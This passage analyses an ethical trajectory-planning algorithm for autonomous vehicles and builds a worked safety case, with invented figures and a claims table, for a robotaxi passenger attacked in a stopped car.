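The most concrete attempt is a working planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote software that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner uses a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if it has no better option. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines risk, comfort and progress. The risk part is

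$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users;
- $J_E$ measures how unequally the path distributes that risk;
- $J_M$ is based on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- $J_R$ is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger;
- each $w$ is a weight, which Geisslinger and colleagues want society to choose.

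The planner discounts each person's risk according to a responsibility value between 0 and just under 1. At 0.5, it ignores half of that person's risk when it calculates the average. The discount is partly meant to discourage people who know a car will stop from running in front of it, so this planner comes closer than the other proposals to dealing with provocation.

The researchers compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar with both planners, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk with the ethical one. The advantage was less clear in the simulated accidents, partly because there were few of them. The researchers did not test the responsibility term, the part of the planner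 meant to deal with provocation, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

The planner also doesn't represent intent. It judges responsibility mainly by whether someone is where the traffic rules allow them to be, so a protester and a man with a hammer get the same responsibility value if they stand in the same spot. Someone who runs into the road to escape a pursuer might get that value too, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not recognise such a case.

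The deeper problem is that the planner counts only collisions. A man hitting the window of a stopped car creates no risk of a collision, so waiting looks perfectly safe for the passenger. A developer would first have to add the risk of assault. Suppose waiting gives her a risk of 0.02, on the planner's scale, and driving off gives the attacker a risk of 0.03. Leaving aside the other terms, the car should go if

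$$0.03\,(1 - r) < 0.02$$

where $r$ is the attacker's responsibility. The car waits if $r$ is below one third and drives off if it is above. Engineers can estimate the two risks, at least roughly. But no measurement can show whether an attacker's safety should count for 70% or 60% of its usual weight, and in this example that decides what the car does.

In the published formulas, $J_B$ is an average over all road users, but $J_R$ is a plain sum. With four people present and a responsibility of 0.5, $J_B$ would add a quarter of the attacker's risk to the cost and $J_R$ would subtract half of it. Together, the two terms would give a path a better score the more it endangered him. The researchers say they want to prevent this, so the missing average is probably a mistake, but an assessor should look for mistakes like it.

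### An argument for one trapped passenger

Suppose a company wants to defend the claim that "a passenger attacked in a stopped car is not exposed to unreasonable risk". She is safe if the car gets away, or the police arrive, before an attacker gets through the glass:

$$t_d + \min(t_e,\ t_p) < t_g$$

where

- $t_d$ is the time from the first blow until the software or a remote agent recognises the attack;
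- $t_e$ is the time from then until the car has driven clear, if it has a path;
- $t_p$ is the time from then until the police arrive;
- $t_g$ is how long the glass holds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company recognises an attack in 20 seconds, the car needs another 30 seconds to leave, the police need 8 minutes to arrive, and the weakest window withstands a hammer for 2 minutes. The car gets away after 50 seconds, before the window would break. The police arrive more than 6 minutes after it would break, which is too late to protect the passenger, though they can still arrest the attacker. In this example, the company could not base its safety argument on calling the police.

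Fulop's windows survived about six minutes of punches, so two minutes may be too pessimistic an estimate for fists, though a sledgehammer could break a window in less than two minutes.

Next, the company has to estimate how often the defences would fail. The earlier assumption of one attack per 100,000 rides gives about 208 attacks a year. If the attacker would carry on until the glass broke in 10% of these, or about 21, and the car has a clear path to drive away in 60% of those 21, attackers would reach about 8 passengers a year, or one in every 2.5 million rides. If company policy forbids the car to move while anyone is close to it, attackers would reach all 21 passengers.

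| Claim | Evidence | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company recognises an attack within 20 seconds | Staged attacks without warning, by day and night | Engineers |
| The glass holds for 2 minutes, and the passenger can still get out | Laboratory tests of every window and door with common tools | Engineers |
| The police arrive within 8 minutes | Dispatch records for each district and hour | Engineers can measure it, but the city controls it |
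| The car finds a clear path whenever there is one | Closed-course tests with dummies, including one lying beside a wheel | Engineers |
| The car may take that path, even if it breaks a traffic rule | A published rule that a public authority has approved | Public or legal decision |
| The attacker's safety counts for a stated amount | Reasons that the company discloses and others can challenge | Public or legal decision |
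| Eight passengers a year is not an unreasonable number | None that a test could supply | Public or legal decision |

The dummy beside the wheel is there because of the Cruise crash in 2023. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the robotaxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian, lost track of her, and then dragged her as it pulled over. A car could lose track of an attacker who falls beside it in the same way. An approved rule should therefore let the car leave only if it can account for everyone it has recently detected nearby. The rule might also require the car to keep to walking pace until it is clear, and to get confirmation from the passenger or a remote agent.

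There is no agreement on who should write such a rule. *Ethics of automated vehicles* examines speeding and mounting the pavement, two cases in which breaking a traffic rule might reduce risk. It concludes that current rules don't suit automated cars but that a separate set of traffic rules for them would be inappropriate. It proposes "ethical goal functions" instead, which would state what the car should aim for. Whatever form the rule takes, someone must write it down before engineers can test whether a car obeys it.

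The last claim in the table is a moral one even by the industry's own standard, ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A company can calculate that attackers would reach eight passengers a year, but it has no special authority to declare that society accepts that risk.

A safety case also has to show why anyone should trust its estimate of risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) calls for this second argument because such estimates depend partly on the experience of the engineers who make them. In this example, laboratory tests could show how long the glass holds, but the 10% share of attackers who persist is a guess. If the true share were 30%, attackers would reach 25 passengers a year instead of 8. More tests of the glass would not correct that error, so the company should study real attacks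 instead.

The 60% share of attacks that leave the car a clear path could also fall once people learn that robotaxis reverse away from trouble, because two attackers can stand at opposite ends of the car. If the share fell to 20%, the number of passengers reached would double to about 17 without any change to the car. The company should therefore state in advance what would make it reopen the argument. An obvious choice would be the first attack in which people deliberately block both ends.
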